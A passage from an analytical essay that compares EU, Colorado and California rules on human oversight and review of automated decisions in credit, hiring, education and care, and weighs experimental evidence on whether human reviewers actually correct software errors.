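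Liability still depends on someone bringing a claim, and disclosure helps applicants do that only if it is specific. A notice that an employer "may use automated tools" gives an applicant little to act on. She would have more reason to complain or ask for a review if the employer told her that software had ranked her application and nobody had opened it.

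## New statutes that define human oversight and review

New laws in Colorado, California and the EU set out what a person must be able to do, or must actually do, for human oversight or review to count. The EU's AI Act deals mainly with the people who oversee the software, California's privacy rules with the person who makes the decision, and Colorado's statute with the person who reconsiders it. Colorado's statute covers employment, loans, schooling and health care, and the other two laws are similarly broad. Under the Colorado statute, for example, an employer that rejects an applicant partly because of a software ranking must tell her what part the software played. The Colorado and California requirements apply from 1 January 2027, and the AI Act's main duties for such decisions follow in December 2027.

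### Which decisions the AI Act covers

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and Annex I brings in AI that forms part of regulated products such as medical devices. In the four sectors the lines run as follows:

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Public bodies' decisions on eligibility for benefits and services, including health care; risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance; emergency dispatch and triage; AI in medical devices that need outside assessment | A private insurer's decision on a claim |
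| Credit | Assessing people's creditworthiness or giving them a credit score | Detecting financial fraud |
| Education | Admission and assignment to schools or courses; evaluating what students have learned; deciding what level of education someone can get; watching for cheating in tests | Timetabling |
| Work | Targeting job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates; decisions on terms, promotion and dismissal; monitoring performance; assigning tasks by behaviour or personal traits | Assigning tasks by location alone |

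Annex III's entry on credit isn't limited to loans, so it would presumably cover the credit check that led a phone company to refuse CK a contract. The entry on work covers contracts with the self-employed, including Uber's drivers. The largest gap is in medical care. If a private European insurer used a program like nH Predict to stop paying for a patient's stay, it would be deciding on a claim, and Annex III doesn't mention claims decisions.

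The AI Act exempts a listed system from the high-risk category if the system does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only sorts documents. But this exception does not cover systems that profile people. A credit score is a profile, so a bank cannot claim the exception by arguing that its loan officers give the score little weight.

Software that only applies rules written by people does not count as AI under the Act, so Cigna's code matching and Ofqual's 2020 formula would probably fall outside it. California and Colorado define the technology much more broadly, as computation on personal data that replaces or assists a human decision. Colorado does exempt tools such as calculators and spreadsheets that people analyse themselves.

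### Five abilities for the overseer

Article 14 places its duties on the company that makes the system. The company must design the software, including what appears on the loan officer's screen, so that people can oversee it effectively. The company must also enable those people to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor how it is working. If a credit model is unreliable for people with short credit histories, the maker has to disclose this, and the loan officer needs to recognize when an applicant has one. Monitoring also covers patterns that can't be seen in a single file, such as refusals doubling in the week after an update.

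Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 22 of the GDPR does not address this problem directly. Article 14's requirement is modest, and a system's maker might argue that an on-screen warning meets it. The maker could do more by having overseers enter their own assessment before they see the system's score, but the Act does not prescribe any particular design.

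Human overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly. A credit score of 470 means little to a loan officer unless she knows what risk it measures, over what period, and which entries in the applicant's file lowered it.

The people overseeing a system must be able to decide not to use it in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Software that disabled the "approve" button for every score below 500 would fail this requirement unless somebody else could reverse the result.

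Finally, the people overseeing the system must be able to intervene or halt it safely with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. This wording suits surgical robots better than banks, but the requirement is also useful in lending. If a data supplier sends corrupted payment records, someone, not necessarily the loan officer, should be able to suspend the scoring before refusals based on those records go out.

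Article 14 requires the software to give the officer these five abilities, so a maker can comply even if the officer never uses any of them.

### The bank's duties and the applicant's explanation

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't define "support", so a regulator or court would have to decide whether it includes enough time for review. If it does, a bank could hardly defend giving its officers ninety seconds per file. Deployers must also tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

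Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The article does not require the decision to be based solely on the system's output, so a loan applicant keeps this right even if a loan officer studied her file carefully.

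Article 86 does not entitle the person affected to have anyone reconsider the decision, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation of the decision. Someone refused a consumer loan can already get an explanation under the Consumer Credit Directive, so the article will matter more to rejected job applicants and students. It offers less to patients because it does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a medical device.

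Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744 delayed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so in practice it will probably be delayed too. Systems already on the market before the new dates will generally be exempt until their makers significantly change the design. A bank could therefore go on using an old scoring model for years without the AI Act's oversight rules applying to it.

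### What Colorado means by review

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when software "materially influences" a consequential decision. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance as a score, ranking or recommendation. Companies may still use software alone to refuse people, but they must give notice that they use it. After an adverse outcome, they have 30 days to describe the software's role and explain the person's rights.

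One of those rights is to ask for "meaningful human review" and reconsideration. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and the statute requires that she:

- considers relevant primary evidence that is available
- has training in conducting the review
- does not default to the system's output
- has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it.

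The company does not have to show her source code, model weights or other trade secrets. The most useful phrase in the list is "primary evidence", which for a loan would include pay slips, bank statements and a letter admitting a mistaken entry. A reviewer who looked only at the score and the software's summary of the file would not meet the definition.

People can also correct factual errors in the data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. For example, an applicant can have a wrongly recorded missed payment corrected, but she cannot demand that the bank change her score from 470 to 550. She has to rely on the bank to recalculate the score or on the reviewer to disregard it.

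The Colorado Department of Law published draft rules in August 2026 that filled in much of the detail. According to Duane Morris (2026), the draft requires, where feasible, a reviewer who did not make the original decision and is not subordinate to the person who did. Management may not steer the reviewer and must protect the reviewer from retaliation. The reviewer may not use automated decision-making technology for the review, which would prevent a company from having one program check another while a person signs the result. The company must answer within 45 days, give reasons specific to the evidence and, where possible, suspend the adverse outcome until then.

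The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives an example in which an employer's software selects 10 of 87 applicants for interviews. The other 77 must receive notices with instructions for requesting a review. Under such a rule, people whose applications no recruiter opened would at least learn that software had affected the result.

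The department adopted final rules on 19 November. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that they extend to companies that manage existing loans or collect debts. The article confirms the right to human review and the rules on when a company may decline it, but does not mention the August draft's standards for the reviewer's independence. Those standards are only proposals unless the adopted text contains them.

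The statute covers less of medicine and government than its list of sectors suggests. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, are generally exempt. These include health insurers and most doctors and hospitals. The department also considers state and local governments outside the act, so a public programme that cut home care the way Arkansas did would not have to offer a review under it.

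### "To the extent commercially reasonable"

Colorado requires companies to provide human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If this phrase is interpreted leniently, any company that automated its decisions to save money could refuse a review because of its cost.

The final rules make it harder for a company to decline a review by requiring it to support its decision with specific evidence. The relevant factors include the potential harm to the person, the cost of the review, its technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. The August draft also listed the company's size, whether the outcome can be reversed, and how much the evidence is likely to help. It presumed that a review was reasonable if someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, a presumption that would rarely cover a refused personal loan.

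Suppose that a lender refuses 2,000 applications a month, that 3% of the applicants ask for a review, and that each review takes 45 minutes:

2,000 × 3% × 0.75 hours = 45 hours a month

That is a little over a quarter of one employee's working time. A large lender would struggle to show that it could not afford this. It would have a better case for instalment loans of $100, where a review might cost more than the lender could earn from the loan. People refused small loans may therefore get no review.

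The availability of qualified staff is a questionable factor. A company that dismissed its loan officers when it bought the software could argue that nobody is left to conduct reviews. The rule would work better if a shortage counted only when the company had made a serious effort to avoid it.

Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months to comply and complained that the department had not estimated compliance costs. The privacy organisation EPIC and two consumer groups urged the department to strengthen the draft rules.

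### The order that holds back enforcement

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the act, although he cannot do so for now. People cannot sue under the act themselves, and the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a correctable violation, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) explains.

The AI company xAI challenged the 2024 law in federal court, and the US Department of Justice joined the case in April 2026. On 27 April the court issued an order that the parties had agreed to. According to Legal 500, the attorney general may not investigate or take action over violations of the old law or its replacement that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order does not invalidate the act.

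xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to make that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), which would mean until about 17 December. (*AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026) instead describes the 28 days as a period that must pass before xAI files.) xAI may decide not to file, in which case it is unclear when the restriction would end.

The order's exact terms matter to anyone refused a loan in January. Moore & Van Allen write that the attorney general cannot enforce the act until the 14 days are over, which might mean he could then pursue earlier violations. But if the order protects violations based on when they occur, as Legal 500 reports, he could never pursue them. A bank that ignored a request for review in January would then be breaking a law in force with no risk of a penalty under it.

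### California: involvement before, appeal after

California's rules come from regulations under its consumer privacy act. They apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. As Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026) sets out, involvement counts only if a person does all of the following:

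- knows how to interpret and use the output to make the decision
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If the loan officer meets all three conditions, the bank's software is not automated decision-making technology under the rules, so the duties attached to that technology do not apply. If she only clicks to confirm, the bank must tell applicants about the software before using it, explain its logic and output on request, and let them opt out and have the decision made another way.

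A business need not offer the right to opt out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must meet essentially the same three conditions, according to Mondaq. A bank can therefore avoid the rules by involving a qualified person before each decision, or avoid offering the opt-out by having one review appeals. Reviewing appeals will often be cheaper, because a person has to examine only the decisions that are appealed.

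An appeal is in one respect less useful to the applicant than an opt-out, because the person who hears her appeal already knows that the software scored her at 470. If she opts out, the software never scores her. But she has to opt out before she knows the result, when she has little reason to think that a person would treat her better.

If software only assesses applicants' ability to do a job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate, the employer must still give notice and explain the software on request, but it need not offer an opt-out or an appeal. The 950 applicants whose files our recruiter never opened might therefore have no right to require her to read them.

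California's rules also leave out smaller businesses. They cover a company only if it has annual revenue of about $28 million or more, processes the personal data of at least 100,000 people or households a year, or earns more than half of its revenue from selling or sharing data. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that Colorado has no such threshold and includes non-profit organisations.

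### Should a qualified person release the company?

Under California's rules, as under Article 22 of the GDPR and its British successor, the main duties no longer apply once a qualified person takes part in the decision. In Colorado, they still apply if the system's output materially influences the result. The final Colorado rules treat an output as potentially influential even if the decision-maker merely reviews it, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026). The AI Act is closer to Colorado's approach, because an Annex III system stays high-risk however carefully people use it.

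There is a good argument for releasing companies. Suppose that two lenders each refuse 1,000 people, and that the software is wrong about 80 of them at each. Careful Bank's officers read every file and catch 60 of the 80 errors. Hasty Bank's officers catch none. In both cases, one in ten of those still wrongly refused asks for a review where the law offers one, and wins:

| | Careful Bank | Hasty Bank |
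|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals by the software | 80 | 80 |
| Left after the officers' first decision | 20 | 80 |
| Left if the law releases Careful Bank only | 20 | 72 |
| Left if both must offer a review | 18 | 72 |

Careful reading before the decision helps 60 people, while the additional right to a review helps two at Careful Bank. If exempting companies from other duties persuades them to employ officers who read the files carefully, applicants gain far more than they lose. Colorado offers no such incentive, because a lender there has to send notices and offer reviews whether or not its officers are careful. The lender might therefore save money by removing officers from the first decision.

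The argument depends on regulators being able to tell the two banks apart. If Hasty Bank also claims that its officers are meaningfully involved, and nobody can disprove it, none of its 80 wrongly refused applicants gets a review. Colorado's test avoids much of this problem, because an outsider can more easily find out that the bank uses a score than how carefully an officer considered it.

Companies in Colorado can still dispute whether the score affected a decision. The August draft rules would have presumed that it did if the decision-maker saw the score and the outcome matched it, unless the company showed otherwise (Mondaq, *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws*, 2026). Crenshaw asked the department to narrow this presumption.

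On balance, Colorado's approach seems better for people who would otherwise never learn that software was involved. The law would be better still if it also gave companies a reason to review carefully the first time. It could, for example, let a company with good records of its officers' work offer a simpler second review, while everyone kept the right to ask for one.

### One refused loan under three laws

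In the earlier example, a woman scored 470, below the bank's cut-off of 500, but had a letter from her old bank admitting that it had caused her missed payment. A loan officer might understand the score, have the power to approve the loan and consider the whole file, yet refuse the loan without having seen the letter.

In the EU, once the high-risk duties apply, the AI Act covers the software even if the officer works carefully. The maker must give her the means to interpret and override the score, and the bank must choose and train her properly. But the Act doesn't require anyone to read the letter. To have it read, the applicant would use her right to a review under the Consumer Credit Directive.

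Colorado's act applies despite the officer's involvement because the score affected the outcome. The bank can add the state's information to the notice that federal credit law already requires. The applicant can ask for the missed payment to be corrected and for a meaningful human review. The reviewer has to consider the letter, which is primary evidence, and cannot simply rely on the 470 points. If the bank refuses a review because of the cost, it needs specific evidence, but the attorney general cannot make it produce any while the court order lasts.

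In California, the officer met all three conditions, so the bank owes the applicant no notice, opt-out or appeal under the automated decision rules. If the officer had merely clicked to confirm, the applicant could have opted out beforehand or shown the letter to somebody on appeal. The officer decided without the letter, the one document that mattered, yet the applicant is worse off under these rules because the officer was conscientious.

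The California rules name lending as a significant decision, but they may largely not apply to an ordinary bank loan. The state's privacy act exempts personal information that financial institutions collect under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, and that information makes up most of a consumer's loan file. If the rules do not apply, the applicant has only her rights under federal credit law, which do not include a human review.

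### What each law requires of the reviewer

The AI Act's requirements concern whoever oversees the system, Colorado's concern the person who reconsiders a decision, and California's concern either the original decision-maker or the person who hears an appeal.

| | EU AI Act | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To disregard, override or reverse the output | To approve, modify or override the decision | To make or change the decision |
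| Information | The system's capacities and limitations, and the means to interpret its output | Primary evidence; the output's intended use, limitations, kinds of input and principal factors | The output and any other relevant information |
| Competence | Necessary competence and training | Training in conducting the review; the August draft adds understanding of the subject | Knowing how to interpret and use the output |
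| Time | No minimum; "necessary support" might include it | No minimum; the August draft gives the company 45 days to answer | No minimum in the three conditions |
| Independence | No general rule; two people must confirm a match in remote biometric identification | Must not default to the output; the August draft asks for someone other than the original decision-maker, where feasible | No separate requirement |

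All three laws give the reviewer authority, but none sets a minimum time for each case. A fixed minimum would be crude, since confirming a simple mistake may take two minutes and checking a complicated income two hours. Requiring records is a better answer, and Colorado's August draft would have made companies keep the times of each review, the evidence available to the reviewer and her written reasons. An investigator could then see whether a reviewer had closed 40 cases in ten minutes and whether her reasons mentioned anything not already in the software's output.

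## Do human reviewers correct the machine?

Colorado, California and the EU set conditions for reviewers because their legislators expect qualified people to catch the software's mistakes. But a reviewer can also overturn a result that was right. Whether her work leaves fewer errors than the software made depends on three quantities:

- *e*, the share of cases that the software gets wrong
- *d*, the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects
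- *f*, the share of the software's correct results that she wrongly overturns.

The error rate after review is:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Say that a bank's software gives the wrong recommendation on 10% of loan applications, and that the loan officer corrects 30% of these errors. If she also overturns 5% of the correct recommendations, the bank makes more wrong decisions than if it had simply followed the software:

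10% × 70% + 90% × 5% = 11.5%

If she overturns only 2% of them, her review helps:

10% × 70% + 90% × 2% = 8.8%

A difference of three percentage points in *f* matters this much because the software is right nine times as often as it is wrong. To correct as many errors as she introduces, the officer must be nine times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a correct one. If the bank buys software that errs in only 2% of cases, she must be 49 times as likely. A reviewer who reduces errors with mediocre software may therefore add errors with good software, even though her judgement hasn't changed.

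The formula gives all errors equal weight. Anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is worse than a bad loan can calculate the two separately and weight them differently.

### What an override rate leaves out

The easiest figure to collect about a reviewer is how often she overrides the software. In 1,000 applications, the officer who made things worse overrides 75 recommendations, 30 of them wrong and 45 correct. Two colleagues could override just as many with very different results:

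| | Errors corrected | Correct results overturned | Overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent officer | 75 | 0 | 75 | 25 (2.5%) |
| Our officer | 30 | 45 | 75 | 115 (11.5%) |
| Hopeless officer | 0 | 75 | 75 | 175 (17.5%) |

In a yes-or-no decision, each justified override removes an error and each unjustified one adds an error. If *o* is the override rate and *q* is the share of overrides that are justified, then:

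final error rate = *e* + *o*(1 − 2*q*)

Review therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are justified. Our officer was right in 30 of 75 overrides, or 40%. If she had overturned only 2% of the correct recommendations, she would have been right in 30 of 48, or 62.5%.

Measuring *q* requires knowing the right answers, and a bank often doesn't know them. It learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. It can therefore check an officer who overrides the software to approve a loan much more easily than one who overrides it to refuse a loan. Researchers avoid this problem by setting up decisions in which they know the right answer, or at least control the advice.

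### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the most relevant experiments, because its participants worked in two of the sectors at issue. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes, or decided how much of a profitable investment to pay back to a lender. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

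In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe three groups of roughly equal size. The first decided without software. The second saw grades from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality. The third saw grades from a "generic" program that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the third group that relying on this program might lead them to discriminate.

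The professionals followed the generic program as readily as the fair one. Without software, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair program this preference disappeared, and with the generic program they discriminated against women and Italians. The warning evidently didn't prevent this, which is a bad sign for any company that hopes to meet the AI Act's requirement on automation bias by putting a warning on the screen. However, no group used the generic program without a warning, so the experiment can't show whether the warning had any effect.

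But the professionals didn't follow either program closely. Even when the software graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but on average they earned no more than the group without software. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The advice still passed its discrimination on to the professionals' choices, even though it didn't improve them.

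The design was somewhat unfair to the reviewers, who saw only six characteristics of each applicant, all of which the generic program also used. In interviews, professionals said that people were better at judging an applicant's particular situation and less tangible qualities, but the experiment gave the reviewers little information about either.

In a University of Washington study of hiring, people followed biased advice much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 575 people in the United States online and analysed 1,526 decisions by the 528 who provided usable data. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two white and two non-white candidates were equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. The researchers simulated the software's recommendations so they could control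 the degree of bias.

Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants favoured white and non-white candidates about equally. When the software recommended only white candidates for well-paid jobs, participants favoured white candidates 90% of the time, and they favoured non-white candidates about as often when it recommended only non-white candidates. With more moderate bias, which the researchers partly modelled on real language models, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the software's. Even participants who rated the advice as poor followed it to some extent.

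Most participants were not professional recruiters, and they risked nothing by choosing badly. But even better recruiters might not detect the discrimination, because the four candidates were equally qualified. Any three were a defensible choice, so a reviewer could not have found an error in any single decision. The discrimination appears only when someone adds up many decisions, so requiring a person to examine each file carefully would not by itself reveal it.

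Participants who first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations (here between race and status), tended to choose up to 13% more candidates who did not fit the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues see this as a reason to study such training further, but the direct comparisons were not statistically significant, so it is too early for employers to rely on it.

### Doctors and language models

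Medicine offers a better test of the error formula, because exam questions have known answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*) gave 16 multiple-choice questions to each of 46 physicians who work in dermatology. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer from a program called CORA, along with passages from guidelines and a textbook, and could change their own answers.

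Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, which looks like a clear success for cooperation between doctors and software. But the published counts also make it possible to work out how the physicians did as reviewers of CORA:

| | Physician right in the end | Physician wrong in the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
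| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

CORA erred in 92 of 736 cases, so *e* is 12.5%. The physicians avoided 31 of those 92 errors (*d* = 34%) and gave a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases that CORA got right (*f* = 10%). The final error rate was 17.4%, much lower than the physicians' 29.2% without help but higher than CORA's 12.5% alone. To improve on CORA alone with the same *d*, they would have needed an *f* below about 5%. In most of the 67 cases, they had started with a wrong answer and didn't adopt the right one.

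The doctors did better with the software, but their review did not, on balance, improve on its output. People who ask whether a human in the loop "works" often have only one of these comparisons in mind. A hospital deciding whether to buy the program cares mainly about whether it helps doctors, while a legislator who requires a doctor to review its output is relying on the doctor to correct it.

Multiple-choice questions favour the machine. A doctor who examines a real patient can notice things that never reach the software, so *d* should be higher in practice. But CORA used Llama-4 Scout, which is far from the strongest model, and doctors would find it harder to improve on a better one.

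The passages that CORA cited were supposed to help physicians check its answers, but they may have led physicians to stop checking. When physicians had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they thought that none of the passages supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the passages at random, so something else about those questions may have misled the physicians. Still, the result is worrying for laws that give reviewers more information about an output on the assumption that it makes them more critical.

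*AI Consilium*, a 2026 benchmark paper on medical second opinions, summarises three randomised trials of doctors using language models. It reports that none of them showed that doctor and software together automatically do better than the software alone. In the first trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer. In the third, published in 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether doctors consulted it before or after forming an opinion.

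Wrong advice can make even specialists much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Real products should be wrong less often, but rarer errors might be even harder to notice, because a doctor who has seen hundreds of good suggestions has little reason to expect a bad one.

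*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covered 106 experiments that predate the newest models. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to improve on the better performer when people alone outperformed the AI, and to do worse when the AI alone outperformed people. This is awkward for regulators because companies have the strongest case for using software where it outperforms their staff.

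### Reviewers who resist a score

Outside the laboratory, professionals sometimes pay much less attention to a score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment with 19,545 real applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The researchers built two similarly accurate models and chose at random which model's score an officer would see. The two models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants.

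An applicant's chance of admission was about the same whether the officer saw the higher or the lower score. Applicants can be reassured that an arbitrary choice between two models didn't decide who got in, but this doesn't show that officers would catch errors. An officer who ignores scores avoids following the wrong ones without having to detect them, and also gets no benefit from accurate ones. Because the two models were similarly accurate, the experiment also couldn't show how officers would respond to a clearly bad one.

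Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, came closer to the ideal. They use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow the score when the one displayed was incorrect, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In a separate study that Lee and colleagues also cite, the gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation was 20% under the algorithm alone, and workers' judgement narrowed it to 9%.

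Discretion can also make decisions worse. In Kentucky, judges could override bail recommendations based on a risk score, and they chose harsher terms than recommended more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Hoffman, Kahn and Li's *Discretion in Hiring* (2018) examined 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often overruled the test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner, even when they had similar applicants to choose from. Many managers apparently overestimated their ability to spot what the test missed, though some may have accepted shorter stays in return for other qualities, such as friendliness.

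Reviewers probably do best when they have relevant information that the software lacks. The child-welfare workers had the details of the call and the admissions officers had essays and letters of recommendation, while the people in the Washington study had four minutes and a set of equally good CVs. No experiment described here tested this explanation directly, and the Kentucky judges show that something other than extra information may drive an override. Still, the explanation is consistent with *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight in which error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. It also supports Colorado's requirement that reviewers consider primary evidence.

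Ben Green drew a bleaker conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after surveying 41 policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make faulty software look acceptable. He therefore proposed that institutions should have to justify using an algorithm before they rely on people to oversee it. The Allegheny workers are a counterexample to any claim that people can never provide such oversight, but they don't show that a bank or an insurer could expect the same from its staff.

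### Measuring the human share

A more sophisticated statistic might measure human control better than an override rate does. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose measuring how much of an outcome comes from the person rather than the machine. Their main example is a weapon whose operator can always override its classification of a target, but the model applies to any decision support system.

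It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an event with probability *p*, the entropy in bits is:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has none. If *Y* is the software's recommendation and *Z* is the final decision, the human share is:

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the decision that remains once we know the recommendation. If the officer confirms every recommendation, no uncertainty remains and her share is 0. If knowing the recommendation doesn't help us predict the decision, her share is 1.

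Take software that recommends refusing half of all applicants, and our officer, who reverses 7.5% of its recommendations, refusals and approvals alike. The bank still refuses half of the applicants, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains is:

*H*(*Z* | *Y*) = −0.075 log₂ 0.075 − 0.925 log₂ 0.925 ≈ 0.38 bits

Her share is therefore about 38%. With an override rate of 2%, it would be 14%. Douer and Meyer find that, for the weapon and similar systems, the human share is often low even when people have major functions. They conclude that broad policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading. Their findings suggest that a person with the final say does not necessarily have most of the influence.

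But the excellent officer and the hopeless officer in the earlier table would also score 38% if they spread their overrides in the same way. An officer who ignored the software and tossed a coin for every applicant would score 100%. The measure shows how far the outcome departs from what the software would predict, and a random override counts as much as a justified one. Using it as a legal test would therefore reward reviewers for being unpredictable.

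A careful reviewer can also score too low. If she reads every file and independently reaches the same conclusions as the software, her share is 0, just as if she had never opened the files. In the admissions experiment, officers' decisions presumably resembled the scores to some extent, because both depended on applicants' school records, and the formula would reduce the officers' share for this resemblance. Yet the scores had little or no effect on the decisions. The researchers had to vary the scores at random to find this out.

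The model also assumes that the system behaves consistently over time, and the weapon example further assumes a rational operator who knows how reliable the machine is. Few loan officers know how reliable their scoring software is. A very low ResQu value is a reasonable basis for investigating a bank's review, but a high value is no reason to assume that the review works.

### Judging before seeing the score

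The most obvious way to stop a score from influencing a reviewer is to hide it until she has formed a view. The officer would read the file, enter "approve" or "refuse", and only then see the 470 points. Psychologists call techniques like this cognitive forcing. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that check software for security flaws, summarises research in which deciding first reduced people's over-reliance on AI.

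Reviewers who have to answer before seeing the machine's answer can still abandon a correct one when the machine disagrees. In the dermatology study, every physician had to answer first, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. They might have abandoned more if they had seen CORA's answer from the start, but the study had no group that did.

Deciding first also takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the whole job. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes and checking a recommendation takes ninety seconds, 1,000 applications take about 167 hours instead of 25. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people asked to oversee software that graded student tests mostly set about regrading all the tests themselves. This may be good oversight, but it leaves an employer little reason to buy the software.

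A bank could compromise by hiding the score for a random tenth of its applications, which would raise the total to about 39 hours. If its officers approved 60% of the applicants whose scores they couldn't see and 45% of the others, the score would almost certainly be influencing them, since chance would rarely produce such a gap between large random groups. The bank would still have to find out which decisions were better.

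None of this helps a job applicant whose file the recruiter never opens. The equivalent for her would be a recruiter who reads some applications before the software ranks them.

### Slower screens and easier objections

A designer can also change how much effort it takes to disagree with the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. In much office software, a single click confirms a recommendation, while an override requires a written explanation or a supervisor's signature.

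Making overrides easier sounds like an improvement, but it depends on the reviewer. Suppose that extra paperwork halves both the errors an officer corrects and the correct results she overturns. For the two officers at the start of this section, the error rates change as follows:

| | Easy to override | Hard to override |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects 30%, wrongly overturns 5% | 11.5% | 10.75% |
| Corrects 30%, wrongly overturns 2% | 8.8% | 9.4% |

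The paperwork limits the damage the first officer does but wastes some of the second officer's ability. A bank that doesn't know which officer it employs can't know whether to make overrides easier. It might be fairer to ask for a short reason whether the officer agrees with the machine or overrides it, so that an officer who wants to finish early has no incentive to agree.

Some evidence supports forcing people to slow down. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs, in which people waited for the AI's suggestion, made their own decision before seeing it, or saw it only on request. Together these designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. A company that lets its staff choose the interface will probably end up with a less effective one.

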